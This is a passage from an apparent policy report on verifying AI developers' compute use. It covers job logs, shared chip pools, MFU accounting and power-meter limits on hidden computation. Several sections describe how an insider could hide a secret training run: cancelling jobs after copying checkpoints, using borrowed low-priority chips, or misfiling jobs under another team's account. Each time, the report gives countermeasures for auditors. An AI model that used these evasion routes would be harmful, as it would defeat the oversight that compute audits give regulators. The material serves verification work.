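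A high share of GPU time in completed jobs also doesn't show that researchers used their chips well. Jeon and colleagues could follow the training progress of about 2,500 Philly jobs, and the completed ones spent an average of 62% of their GPU time on the last 0.1% of improvement. Cancelling such a job early would have saved more than half of its compute and lost almost no improvement, but it would have lowered the cluster's completion figures.

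### Interruptions within a single large run

A long training run can fail many times and still succeed. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a run that started 28 times in ten days on 1,000 GPUs at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Depending on how the developer restarts it, such a run might appear in the log as one job or as 28, most of them failed or cancelled.

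Meta's 2024 training run for Llama 3 is the best-known case of frequent interruptions. According to Wan and colleagues, the run used 16,384 H100s for 54 days and stopped every 2.78 hours on average, which comes to about 466 interruptions.

The cost of each one depends largely on how often the run saves a checkpoint. Suppose the example developer trains a model on 10,000 chips for the month and saves every 30 minutes. If failures come at random moments, each one wipes out 15 minutes of work on average, or 2,500 GPU-hours. Failures should be rarer than in Meta's run because there are fewer chips to break. If they are proportional to the number of chips, the run fails every 4.6 hours, or about 158 times in the month:

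158 × 2,500 ≈ 395,000 GPU-hours.

That is 5.5% of the 7.2 million GPU-hours the run holds, before counting the time it takes to find each fault and restart.

ByteDance has reduced these losses considerably. Wan and colleagues report that a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97% of its total time on productive training, a share known as the effective training time ratio. ByteDance kept spare machines ready to replace broken ones and designed its system to save a checkpoint at every training step. Saving checkpoints this often slowed training by less than 1% in tests.

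The "up to 97%" figure is the level at which the cumulative ratio settled. Late in the run, the ratio fell slightly when engineers introduced a new feature and the machines began to fail more often. A month-long run of a model with a less familiar design had a lower ratio. ByteDance made these measurements on its own system, so other developers may do worse.

Even at 97%, the loss is large in absolute terms. Taking three months as 90 days, the run occupied 20.7 million GPU-hours and lost 3% of them, or about 620,000. The example developer's 10,000-chip run would lose 216,000 GPU-hours in one month at 97% and 720,000 at 90%.

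Most of these hours have no effect on the unexplained residual. The job holds its chips while engineers look for the fault and while it repeats old work, so all of that time is logged as work. A few hours fall outside the job. When ByteDance's system can't tell which machine is at fault, it removes a whole group, typically eight machines of which only one or two are faulty. The healthy machines are then tested, and a developer could record their time as an outage or as idle time.

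Developers sometimes repeat work on purpose. After changing the code, ByteDance's engineers may roll a run back several steps and rerun them to check that the new version gives exactly the same results as the old one. Changes to code or data caused 17.3% of the roughly 55,000 training incidents that ByteDance recorded in three months. If an auditor finds the same steps twice in a log and no machine failure to explain them, the engineers might have repeated the steps deliberately to check a change.

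### What a final state leaves out

A job's final state doesn't show what the job was for or whether anyone kept its output. Hu and colleagues call jobs "still successful" if users stop them once the model is good enough. A job may also save an excellent model shortly before it crashes, or run to completion and produce a model that nobody wants.

This helps someone who wants to train a model in secret under an exploratory grant. He can train it until it is good enough, copy the last checkpoint and cancel the job. If a colleague asks, he can say the idea didn't work. The log would contain no false entry, because he did run the job and cancel it.

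Suppose that cancelled jobs hold 60% of the example developer's logged time, in line with the Shanghai figure. That is 36.7 million GPU-hours. If insiders have misdescribed just 2% of that time, then

61.2 million × 0.60 × 0.02 ≈ 734,000 GPU-hours,

which is about 1,020 chips running for the whole month. At an MFU of 40% it would supply about 10²⁴ FLOP.

As with the table, the 60% share for cancelled jobs may be too high for a fleet that also serves customers. If research takes the same share of logged work as of approved work, it uses about 37 million GPU-hours. If cancelled jobs take 60% of that, 2% of their time is about 445,000 GPU-hours, or some 620 chips. To notice either amount, an auditor would have to estimate how much of the cancelled time was genuine to within a few per cent, and a job's final state doesn't show whether it was genuine.

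Falsely recording the job as failed would be riskier. If the developer's log looked like SAKURAONE's, real failures would use fewer than 200,000 GPU-hours a month, so a false failure of 734,000 GPU-hours would stand out. If the log looked like Philly's, the false failure would add only about 7% to the total for failed jobs. The developer's past logs would show which pattern is closer to normal.

Relatively few jobs hold most of the cancelled time, which helps the auditor. The insider would gain little by splitting 734,000 GPU-hours into thousands of small jobs. Single-machine jobs held only 1.8% of GPU time at SAKURAONE, equivalent to 1.1 million GPU-hours in the example month, so his jobs would raise the single-machine total by about two-thirds. He would do better to hide the hours in a few large jobs, but there are fewer of those, so the auditor could question the people who ran them, or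 at least a sample.

### Should discarded work count?

The cluster logs count every GPU-hour equally, whatever became of the work. People who measure the compute behind a single model disagree about whether to count all of it equally. Much of the disagreement is about discarded branches. If a model's results suddenly get worse during training, its developers may go back to an earlier checkpoint, change some settings and continue from there, discarding the training done since that checkpoint. A similar question is whether to count recomputation, the calculations that chips repeat.

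The Frontier Model Forum's guidance excludes discarded branches and recomputation from a model's total compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, by Casper, Bailey and Schreier, favours counting them.

Counting discarded training branches can decide whether a legal duty applies. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the training that led to its final model and another 2 × 10²⁵ on branches it discarded. The model exceeds a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP only if the branches are counted.

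The best reason to leave repeated work out of a model's compute count is that regulators use compute as a rough guide to capability. If a machine breaks and a run has to repeat a day of training, the model learns nothing extra from the second attempt. Counting both attempts would make the model look more capable than an identical one whose training wasn't interrupted.

It seems reasonable to exclude repeats forced by a machine fault, but much harder to justify excluding branches that the developer chose to run and then abandoned. Developers often learn from discarded branches. They may discover which data caused the trouble, which improves the final model even though it inherits nothing directly from the branch. Excluding branches also gives the developer a reason to call as much work as possible "discarded". This is a practical concern because the cluster logs show that much of the time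 on large jobs goes to jobs that are eventually cancelled.

A reconciliation has to include failed and discarded work, because that work also occupied the chips. A developer's published total may leave it out, which matters if the auditor compares that total with the log. For example, the planned run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 3.5 million GPU-hours. If the log shows 4.2 million, the developer may reply that the other 0.7 million went to discarded branches, which its published total rightly excluded. This could well be true. But the undeclared workload she is looking for would also take about 0.7 million GPU-hours, so she would need the developer to list the excluded work separately and support it with evidence.

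### Records that could support a claimed failure

A hardware fault tends to leave evidence in several places. When an Nvidia GPU malfunctions, its driver may write a numbered error, called an Xid, to the operating system's log. The training program stops with an exit code that hints at the reason, and traffic between the machines drops. The restart history then shows which machine the developer removed and which one replaced it, and the new attempt begins from the step of the last saved checkpoint. According to Wan and colleagues, ByteDance's system automatically monitors errors, exit codes and network traffic. It also stores every change to the training code in a database, which could help explain restarts not caused by hardware.

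Any one of these records would be fairly easy to forge, but making them all agree would take more work. Records held by another company are better still, because the staff who run the developer's scheduler can't edit them, while they may well control all the others. Three of the 21 faults at SAKURAONE required the vendor to help replace hardware, so the vendor should have its own account of what broke and when.

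An auditor can also check whether a claimed failure lasted a plausible time. ByteDance usually noticed faults with clear error messages within about a minute and located them in 2 to 15 minutes. A job that hung without an obvious cause once took over an hour and a half to diagnose by hand, and finding a GPU that was silently producing wrong results took more than eight hours of testing. Suppose a team at the example developer says that a single GPU error kept 10,000 chips from useful work for three days. That would account for 720,000 GPU-hours, and the auditor should ask why the repair took so long and what the chips were doing in the meantime. Electricity readings alone might not show whether the chips were doing useful work, because a run that is repeating lost work also keeps its chips busy.

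Developers can't fairly be expected to show a hardware error for every failure. In 19 ByteDance runs on at least 9,600 GPUs each, engineers resolved 22.7% of failures by restarting after tests had found nothing wrong, and assumed the cause was a temporary fault. Nvidia's diagnostic tool caught only 70% of the GPUs that were silently corrupting data. Smaller operators may also keep poor records. At SAKURAONE, the incident reports came from chat messages whose times were too imprecise for Konishi and colleagues to calculate how long repairs took.

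A single unexplained failure is therefore weak evidence of anything, but twenty in one team's jobs would be worth investigating if other teams on the same machines had only two or three.

Cancelled jobs are harder to check because there may have been no fault to leave evidence. The auditor can ask for the training results up to the cancellation to see whether the model had stopped improving. She can also check what happened to the checkpoints. If a team says a run was useless but another job loaded its final checkpoint a week later, the run was evidently useful to someone. If the team has deleted the checkpoints, she can't test the model. The deletion proves little, since a large model's checkpoint can take up terabytes and researchers have good reason to delete the ones they don't need.

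## Can shared capacity be traced to a purpose?

Before an auditor can question the people behind a suspicious job, she has to know whose it was. That is easy when each team has its own chips, but many companies pool their chips across teams. One team's job may then occupy chips that management promised to another team, and a single job may do work for dozens of teams at once.

Companies accept this because fixed shares waste chips. In 2020, each group using SenseTime's Helios clusters had its own section and could not borrow from another group's. Hu and colleagues found that some sections of one cluster were over 90% busy most of the time while others mostly stayed below 65%, so jobs queued even though the cluster had idle chips.

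### How a shared pool works

According to Meta, its leadership approves a plan for AI training hardware, the company buys the servers, and internal platforms then allocate the capacity and meter its use. A team's share is usually a quota, the number of chips it is entitled to use at one time.

*MAST* (Choudhury, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's scheduler for training jobs, also called MAST. Each team has a quota and a priority level, which managers set by hand according to the team's importance to the business. Jobs within the quota have that priority, and MAST guarantees to start them within a certain time. Once the quota is full, the team can still submit jobs, but only at the lowest priority. These jobs run only if chips are free, and they lose those chips when a higher-priority job arrives. Between jobs of equal priority, MAST favours those that have waited longer and those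 from teams that have used less. Slurm, the scheduler on the Helios clusters, offers a similar rule called fair-share.

Suppose three teams at the example developer share 20,000 chips, with quotas of 8,000 for Team A and 6,000 each for Teams B and C. On Monday, Team A has filled its quota, Team B is using 4,000 chips and Team C 5,000. The other 3,000 are idle, so the scheduler lends them to Team A. On Wednesday, Team B submits a job that needs 2,000 chips. The job is within Team B's quota, so the scheduler saves checkpoints of some of the jobs Team A is running on borrowed chips, stops them and gives their chips to Team B. The stopped jobs return to the queue and resume later, perhaps on different machines.

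Some chips sit idle because a large job can't start yet. A training run needs all its chips at once, so if it needs 5,000 and only 3,000 are free, those 3,000 go unused. Kant, a scheduler from the Chinese company ZTE, runs smaller jobs on them in the meantime, a practice called backfilling. If the large job has waited too long, Kant stops the smaller ones (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, *Kant*, 2025). Operators can also turn off borrowing between teams.

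Other schedulers clear space for large jobs in advance. In a simulation in *Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication Alignment* (2025), the scheduler received notice at 18:00 that a large training job would arrive at 22:00 and began to reserve more than 1,200 machines. The share of machines with a job fell from 90% to below 50%. A steady fall from 90% to 50% over the same four hours in the 20,000-chip pool would leave about an additional 16,000 GPU-hours idle. That is a small amount, but somebody has to decide whether to assign it to the coming job or to no job.

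### How much work runs at low priority?

Under MAST, jobs held 98% of the available GPU time in Meta's pool, according to Choudhury and colleagues, who credit low-priority experiments with keeping the clusters busy. MAST preempted each workload once on average. The median GPU workload ran for 20 minutes at a stretch, though the longest 1% of stretches lasted 66 hours or more. An auditor may therefore have to combine several entries, possibly from different data centres, to find out how much compute one piece of work used.

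It is harder to tell how much of the work used borrowed chips. The top four of MAST's seven priority levels held 93% of workloads, and another 6% had no stated priority and so ran at the lowest level. Such a small share of low-priority workloads is hard to reconcile with clusters that low-priority work keeps full. The low-priority jobs may have been unusually large, or the figures may show each team's normal priority, before any of its jobs were moved to the lowest level for exceeding the quota.

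Shares of workloads are also a poor guide to shares of compute, because a few large jobs can take most of the chip time, as they did at SAKURAONE. The imbalance was even greater at Google, whose scheduler, Borg, handles ordinary computing as well as AI. Tirmazi, Barker and colleagues found in *Borg* (2020) that the top 1% of jobs there used over 99% of resources. They also found that jobs had moved from Borg's free tier to its "best-effort batch" tier, so a rise in one class of work can partly reflect relabelling.

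Alibaba has published better evidence on how often low-priority jobs lose their chips. *GFS* (Duan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) covers a cluster of 10,365 GPUs over four weeks in October 2024. The scheduler evicted about half of the low-priority jobs on average. The rate peaked at 93.5% between 10:00 and noon, compared with 2.3% in quiet hours.

An insider who wanted to train a model in secret could use these gaps. Under rules like Meta's, he wouldn't have to ask for a larger quota, and the 3,000 chips that Team A borrows would supply 720,000 GPU-hours three times over. The morning evictions would slow him down, but regular checkpoints would save most of his progress. His jobs would still appear in the log under some account, so the auditor could find them by adding up each account's low-priority hours as well as its hours within quota.

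### Charging by quota or by use

Suppose each team's use of the three-team pool fluctuates but averages 11,000 chips for Team A, 4,000 for Team B and 5,000 for Team C over the month. The developer can charge each team for its quota or for what it used.

| Team | Quota, chips | Average use, chips | Charge by quota, million GPU-hours | Charge by use, million GPU-hours | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
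| A | 8,000 | 11,000 | 5.76 | 7.92 | +2.16 |
| B | 6,000 | 4,000 | 4.32 | 2.88 | −1.44 |
| C | 6,000 | 5,000 | 4.32 | 3.60 | −0.72 |
| Total | 20,000 | 20,000 | 14.40 | 14.40 | 0 |

The two methods differ by 3,000 chips for Team A, or 2.16 million GPU-hours, even though nobody has done anything improper. There is a decent argument for each. Team A's borrowed chips were worth less than its own because it could lose them at any time, so charging the team full price seems harsh. But a reconciliation requires knowing who ran what, and only a charge by use shows that.

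If the finance department mixes the methods, charging Team A by use and the other two teams by quota, the charges add up to 16.56 million GPU-hours, which is 2.16 million more than the pool can deliver. Discounts have the opposite effect. Cloud companies typically discount low-priority capacity by 60% to 90%, according to Duan and colleagues. If the developer charges by use but takes 75% off borrowed hours, Team A pays for the equivalent of 6.30 million GPU-hours, and the three bills together fall 1.62 million short of the hours the chips were in use. An auditor should therefore reconcile hours and ignore internal prices.

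### Chips that move between customers and research

A developer needs enough chips to serve its customers at the busiest time of day, which leaves some spare at other times. Researchers can use the spare chips, but only if the chips can be switched quickly between serving and research.

ModelLess, a system built by the Chinese technology company Ant Group, moves a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) from the GPUs to the server's ordinary memory when the model has received no requests for a set time, such as 60 seconds. The GPUs can then run other work, such as batch jobs or the practice attempts used in reinforcement learning. Shi, Wu and colleagues report in *ModelLess* (2026) that one large model took about a second to release its GPUs and about four seconds to resume, compared with over four minutes to start from scratch.

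They replayed a week of requests to little-used models on 1,100 GPUs to estimate how much time such a system could lend. Other work could have used about 38% of the GPU time. They call this an idealised upper bound because it assumes that other work is always waiting and fits whatever chips are free. A busy flagship model would presumably leave less time for other work. With a waiting time tuned to each model, the lendable share was 46% in the ordinary week and 54.5% in a holiday week.

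With the 60-second rule, returning customers would have reclaimed each GPU about 99 times a day. The median idle stretch lasted 62 seconds, but stretches of more than an hour made up 59% of the idle GPU time. An hourly log of each GPU's user would therefore be roughly accurate for the long stretches but unreliable for the short ones.

A coarser record could be wrong by much more. Suppose the example developer assigns 36,000 chips to serving customers, but 12,000 of them switch to research for eight hours every night.

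| Million GPU-hours a month | If the record follows each chip's assignment | If the record follows each chip's actual work |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 25.92 | 23.04 |
| Research on those chips | 0 | 2.88 |
| Total | 25.92 | 25.92 |

The record by assignment counts 2.88 million GPU-hours of research as serving, four times the undeclared workload of 720,000. The error is easy to miss because the record's serving total is close to the 26 million GPU-hours the developer had approved. An inspector who visited at noon would find all 36,000 chips serving customers, which would match the record. She would do better to visit at random hours and ask for a log entry at every handover.

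Even chips that stay in one place and are described as "serving" may not be handling customer requests. Ant Group had about 4,000 GPUs assigned to the kind of models that Shi and colleagues studied, and about 3,000 of them received no genuine customer requests in either of the two weeks examined. The activity they showed came from automatic health checks. The company kept the models on those GPUs ready for later tests or in case it needed to return to an earlier version.

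Ant Group's figures may not apply to the largest American developers, which have different customers and a greater shortage of chips. These developers have more reason to lend out every spare hour of chip time, so their shared capacity could well be harder to trace to a purpose.

### A model service that many teams share

Researchers also use finished models, for example to write training data or to grade another model's answers. Running a separate copy for every team would be wasteful, so a developer may set up an internal service that all teams share. The service groups requests into batches, because a GPU can answer many at once in little more time than it takes to answer one. One GPU may therefore be processing requests from several teams at the same time.

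The scheduler's log contains just one job here, which belongs to the service and runs all month. To learn who used the service, an auditor needs its record of requests and a rule for dividing the compute among users. The obvious rule is to count tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

Suppose the service holds 2,000 chips for the month, or 1.44 million GPU-hours, and has two users. One team asks for short summaries of long documents, which takes 900 billion tokens of input and 100 billion of output. The other asks for long answers to short questions, which takes 100 billion tokens of input and 400 billion of output. If every token counts equally, the first team accounts for two-thirds of the GPU-hours, or 960,000.

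But a model can read many input tokens at once, whereas it normally writes its answer one token after another, so output tokens usually take more chip time. If an output token counts as five input tokens, the first team's share is

(900 + 5 × 100) ÷ (900 + 5 × 100 + 100 + 5 × 400) = 40%,

or 576,000 GPU-hours. Changing the weight from one to five moves 384,000 GPU-hours from one team to the other. The true weight depends on the model, the hardware and the length of the requests, so any fixed number is something of a convention.

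Idle time makes this worse. If the service needs 2,000 chips only because one team sends all its requests on Friday afternoon, a token rule charges the other teams for chips that sit idle the rest of the week. ModelLess would avoid some of this by charging each service only for the time it holds GPUs, but the service's users would still have to divide that charge among themselves.

A rule that divides all of a service's GPU-hours among its users can also hide misuse. Suppose the person who runs the service takes 500 of its 2,000 chips for his own project. The other 1,500 still answer every request, and the rule spreads all 1.44 million GPU-hours over the genuine users, including the 360,000 that his project used. The auditor's best clue is the number of GPU-hours per token, which would be a third higher than it should be. A newer model or a quiet month could also raise that number, so she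 would want to send the service a known set of requests and measure how much chip time they need.

### Where the fleet ends

All of these calculations take the 100,000 chips as given, but it can be hard to say which chips belong in a real developer's total. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), whereas Google owns an enormous fleet but rents much of it to other companies or uses it outside its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind.

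Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates DeepMind's share of Google's working fleet at the end of 2025. Google has said that its cloud business received about half of its compute for AI. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models used 35% of that half, mainly to answer business customers' requests, and that DeepMind's research and products used 57% of the other half:

0.50 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.57 = 46%.

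The 90% interval runs from 32% to 67%, or about 1.0 to 2.6 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI describes parts of this estimate as guesswork, and an auditor inside Google should be able to make a much more accurate one. But she would face the same problem of definition, since it is unclear how much of DeepMind's work supports older products such as advertising.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also run other developers' models on their own chips and sell access to those models, which makes it unclear whether the compute belongs in the developer's total. Anthropic pays for the compute behind these sales and counts all the revenue as its own, so Epoch AI includes that compute in Anthropic's total. OpenAI did not pay for the compute when Microsoft sold OpenAI's models, and Epoch AI leaves it out of OpenAI's total. Including it could increase that total by up to 25%.

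The same organisation can change the convention between publications. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) said that counting sales through cloud companies would raise Anthropic's total by roughly 25%. By September, Epoch AI put this compute at about 10% of the total and treated it as already included. Adding the 25% to the September figure would count some chips twice.

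An auditor reconciling a compute budget should probably ask who decides what runs on each chip. OpenAI's staff can't easily divert chips that Microsoft controls to a secret training run, so those chips matter little to an auditor of OpenAI, regardless of who receives the revenue. By the same test, some of the compute that Anthropic pays for may be outside its control. The auditor should list that compute separately so that the payments still match the invoices.

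### What invoices and provider records add

Invoices are most useful for checking the number of chips. Suppose the example developer rents 60,000 of its 100,000 chips. The cloud company's records should show 43.2 million GPU-hours for the month. If the developer's own list includes only 59,000 rented chips, it omits 720,000 GPU-hours of capacity. For the 40,000 chips it owns, the developer has purchase records but no monthly statements from an outside company.

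But an invoice covers reserved chips even when they aren't used, and it can omit work that was done. Duan and colleagues note that cloud providers can't charge for low-priority jobs that they evict before a guaranteed period ends. An auditor who wants hours of use should therefore ask the provider when the developer had each machine, as well as what the provider charged.

Invoices that show only the amount charged are weaker evidence. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2024 as 384,000 H100-equivalents based on its electrical power and 506,000, about a third more, based on its cloud spending. The estimates for the end of 2025 were much closer, at 1.74 million based on power and 1.64 million based on spending. An auditor with the contracts wouldn't have to guess the prices, as Epoch AI did, but would still have to subtract charges for storage and other services.

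Subletting can also cause accounting errors. xAI agreed in 2026 to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic. If each company's fleet included the site, adding the two fleets would count it twice. Within one company, subletting can create a mismatch between the list of chips and the log. If the example developer sublets 2,000 chips but still counts them in its capacity, that capacity includes 1.44 million GPU-hours for which its scheduler has no jobs, twice the unexplained residual in the example month.

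### Which errors cancel out

Mistakes about who used a chip cancel out across the fleet, provided the developer uses one method throughout. An hour wrongly added to one team's account is missing from another's, so the differences in the three-team table add up to zero. Recording research as serving, or using a poor rule to divide a shared service's compute, has the same effect. These mistakes don't change the residual, however large they are.

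Mistakes about which chips belong to the fleet don't cancel out, because the hours have no second entry to balance them. If a developer leaves a cluster it has sublet in the capacity figure, the residual rises, or the idle time does if the developer counts those hours as idle. If it omits a rented cluster from both the capacity figure and the log, neither the residual nor the idle time changes, so only an outside record such as an invoice could reveal the omission.

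An insider would therefore prefer an error that leaves the pool's total unchanged. Suppose someone in Team A runs a secret project on 1,000 of the team's 11,000 chips and files its jobs under Team C's account. Team A's logged use falls from 7.92 to 7.20 million GPU-hours, and Team C's rises from 3.60 to 4.32 million. The pool's total stays at 14.40 million. Team C appears to have planned well, because its logged use now matches its quota exactly.

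Team C is the most likely to notice, but only if it has a reason to look. If the developer charges by quota, Team C's bill stays the same and nobody there has to read the list of jobs. If the developer charges by use, the bill rises by 20%, and the team's manager will probably want to know why.

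## How precisely can total computation be measured?

An auditor who has traced every job to its team knows how long each job occupied its chips, but not how much arithmetic the chips did in that time. The hours are fairly easy to check. Baker and colleagues suggest metering the equipment that supplies power to each server, with cameras and tamper-evident packaging to reveal whether anyone has bypassed the meters. They expect many other methods to work too, because a running chip differs physically from an idle one in several ways.

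Operations are much harder to count, because utilisation varies widely and there is no simple way to work out from outside how fast a chip is calculating. A chip can look busy while calculating very little. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) explains that when a program spends most of its time moving data to and from memory, the standard reading of GPU utilisation can stay high while model FLOP utilisation (MFU) falls.

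Developers state the size of a training run in FLOP, but their logs are in GPU-hours. If the example developer's planned run takes 4.2 million GPU-hours instead of 3.5 million, its MFU may have been 33% instead of 40%, or 0.7 million GPU-hours may have gone to something else. To tell which, the auditor has to know the run's MFU to within a few percentage points.

### What counts as an operation?

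Suppose a developer declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, but its chips repeat half of those operations, so they execute 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The declaration is still correct because it excludes repeated operations, as MFU does. Metered electricity use, like HFU, reflects all the operations executed.

How much computation a run repeats depends on how its engineers manage memory. In each training step, the model processes some data (the forward pass), and the program then calculates how to adjust the model's weights (the backward pass), which takes roughly twice as many operations. To save memory, the program can discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculate them when the backward pass needs them. Repeating the entire forward pass increases the work from three units to four, so a run that needs 10²⁵ FLOP without repetition would execute about 1.33 × 10²⁵. Repeating only selected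 parts adds far less. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) reports an MFU of 56.3% and an HFU of 57.0% for a model with a trillion parameters.

Honest developers can miscalculate how much computation a run used. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a training run whose software reported an MFU of 26%, while counters built into the chips indicated 34%. The expected gap was only one or two percentage points. The software's formula had left out the repeated forward pass, and correcting it raised the reported figure to 33%, though this figure is closer to HFU because it includes repeated work. Before the correction, nearly a quarter of the chips' arithmetic was unexplained. In a run of 3.5 million GPU-hours, that share would be about 0.8 million GPU-hours, slightly more than the undeclared workload of 720,000 that the example auditor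 is looking for.

Developers also differ in what they include when they calculate MFU. *Innata-0* (2026) gives two figures for the same stretch of training on video, 25.28% for the main model alone and 31.04% when a fixed component that also had to run is included. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an MFU of 21% for steady training and 18% when the average includes the slow period after each restart. All four figures are legitimate, but an auditor who mixed them up could misjudge a run by as much as if they had mistaken an MFU of 33% for one of 40%.

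One possible safeguard is to estimate the compute twice. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, distinguish a hardware-based estimate from a parameter-based one, and list agreement between the two as a way to verify a declared figure. The hardware-based estimate is the usual multiplication of chip time, peak speed and utilisation, whereas the parameter-based one starts with the model. A common approximation, which the *Beam Model Technical Report* uses, is six operations for each active parameter and each token of training data. A model with 100 billion active parameters and 8.3 trillion tokens would need

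6 × 10¹¹ × 8.3 × 10¹² ≈ 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

However, the two estimates can agree simply because they rely on the same inputs. Developers usually calculate MFU from the size of the model and the number of tokens it processes per second. If the auditor puts that MFU into the hardware-based estimate, she gets the parameter-based estimate back, whatever else the chips were doing. She needs a utilisation figure from another source, such as the chips' own counters.

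### Three ways to account for the chips' work

Baker and colleagues describe three options for a verifier who relies on sensors outside the chips. For each, they assume that the verifier has separately confirmed the declared work, for example by re-running parts of it.

The simplest option is to assume that the developer ran its declared work efficiently. The verifier counts the chip-hours in use and calculates how many of them the declared work explains:

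chip-hours accounted for = declared model operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed MFU).

Baker and colleagues recommend a high assumed MFU, so that a developer can't free up hours for undeclared work by being more efficient than the verifier expected. But this penalises honest developers whose engineering is average. If the example run achieves 40% and the verifier assumes 50%, the formula accounts for 2.8 million of its 3.5 million GPU-hours and leaves 0.7 million unexplained. If the verifier instead assumes 40% and the run achieves 50%, the run uses only 2.8 million GPU-hours but the formula attributes 3.5 million to it, so the verifier could miss 0.7 million GPU-hours of undeclared work.

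The verifier could find out what MFU similar workloads have achieved on similar clusters, or model the highest MFU theoretically achievable, though Baker and colleagues expect significant uncertainty to remain. They also suggest giving honest developers technical help to reach the MFU that the verifier assumes.

Another option is to estimate the number of operations from physical measurements. The verifier records the chips' power over time and multiplies it by the number of operations they perform per unit of energy. Since this total includes repeated operations, the verifier has to allow for them when deciding how much the declared work explains:

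hardware operations accounted for = declared model operations × (HFU ÷ MFU).

The strictest assumption is a ratio of 1, meaning no repetition. Under it, an honest run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP that repeats every forward pass leaves about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations unexplained, more than the example's undeclared workload of about 10²⁴ FLOP. If the verifier instead allows a ratio of 1.33 and the run repeats nothing, 1.7 × 10²⁴ undeclared operations could pass as repetition. An agreed limit on the ratio would reduce the problem, but Baker and colleagues warn that banning repetition would make training substantially less efficient. Such a limit suits inference better, because inference doesn't normally repeat operations.

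Estimating total computation from energy use also depends on knowing how many operations a chip performs per unit of energy, which varies with the work. Baker and colleagues think a verifier might end up with a "menu of options", because the same energy reading could mean one number of operations for training and another for inference.

The remaining option avoids counting operations. The verifier learns the physical signature of each declared workload, such as its pattern of power use or data traffic, and checks which chip-hours match:

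chip-hours accounted for = chip-hours with an expected signature.

An honest developer could fail this check if an ordinary software change altered the signature. The check could also miss undeclared work that closely resembled the declared work, and Baker and colleagues call for research into how easily that could happen. They also see signatures as a useful supplement to the first formula, because a change that made a job much more efficient might alter its signature. The first two formulas don't combine well for training, since one assumes the highest plausible MFU and the other assumes that MFU equals the HFU estimated from the sensors.

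### What a power meter can rule out

The preprint *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026, revised in November) calculates how much hidden computation a power reading could leave room for when the operator controls everything except the meter. The calculation assumes that the meter is trustworthy and perfectly accurate, and that the declared work really ran, which a power meter cannot confirm by itself.

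The total energy that the meter records has three parts:

measured energy = energy of declared work + energy of hidden work + overhead.

Overhead is the energy the chip draws regardless of its calculations, plus the energy used for things such as cooling. The verifier sees only the total energy use. She knows how many operations were declared, but not exactly how much energy each one took, because that depends on the number format, the values in the data, where the chip stores them and its voltage. The declared operations could therefore account for a range of totals, and undeclared work could go unnoticed within that range.

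Kimpson and colleagues express the result as β (beta), the largest amount of hidden computation that the verifier cannot rule out from the power reading, divided by the machine's capacity. Capacity is the most operations the machine could perform in the period in the declared number format. If β is 0.1, the verifier cannot rule out hidden computation equal to a tenth of capacity.

Energy sets one limit on β:

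β ≤ h × (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_hidden + ΔE ÷ (r_hidden × C).

- h is the share of capacity C that the declared work uses.
- r_high and r_low are the most and least energy that a declared operation might take.
- r_hidden is the least energy that a hidden operation might take.
- ΔE is the uncertainty in the overhead.

The first term is the uncertainty about the declared work. It grows with h because more declared work means more energy use that the verifier can't determine exactly. The second term is the uncertainty about the overhead. Both are divided by r_hidden, since a given amount of unexplained energy could power more operations if each one used less energy.

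The other limit is time, because hidden work can use only the capacity that the declared work leaves free:

β ≤ (1 − h) × γ.

Here γ (gamma) is the chip's peak speed in the hidden work's number format divided by its peak speed in the declared format. The smaller limit applies. A fully occupied machine has no room for hidden work, and an almost idle one has little uncertain energy, so β is highest somewhere in between.

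### The A100 measurements

To get values for these formulas, Kimpson and colleagues multiplied matrices on the A100, an older Nvidia chip, using five number formats, six kinds of data and two memory arrangements. The number format mattered most, changing the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5, compared with 1.88 for the data and 1.04 for memory. The researchers assumed that the verifier could confirm the declared format. For 16-bit numbers, each operation took 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule).

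They then added varying amounts of extra work to a fixed ten-second window and measured how quickly energy use rose as the work increased. The extra operations that used the least energy, on 8-bit whole numbers, took at least 0.51 picojoules each. They also measured the chip in five resting states and, after allowing for meter error, put the uncertainty in the overhead at 41.2 watts. The A100's published peak speed is twice as high for the 8-bit format as for the 16-bit one, so γ is 2.

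With these figures, β reaches its maximum when the declared work uses 42% of capacity:

energy limit: 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16

time limit: (1 − 0.42) × 2 = 1.16.

β can exceed 1 because it is defined relative to the chip's capacity in the declared format, and the chip can run the other format twice as fast. In the worst case, the power reading can't rule out more hidden work than the machine could have done in total in its declared format.

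The 1.16 is an upper bound and may be too pessimistic, because it sets every uncertain quantity to its least favourable value, and perhaps no real program could produce all those values at once. To find out how much hidden work was possible in practice, Kimpson and colleagues ran pairs of programs on another A100. The two programs in each pair used the same total energy, but one did extra work equal to 0.19 to 0.41 of the machine's capacity. The worst case on this hardware is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

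Both ends of that range are bad for a verifier that has only a meter. The table shows that more information lowers the upper bound considerably. Each row also assumes the conditions in the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Upper bound on β |
|---|---|
| The power reading and the declared number format | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it under known chip conditions | 0.34 |
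| Hidden work costs as much per operation as a realistic language-model calculation | 0.071 |
| The chip was warm and in use throughout | 0.059 |

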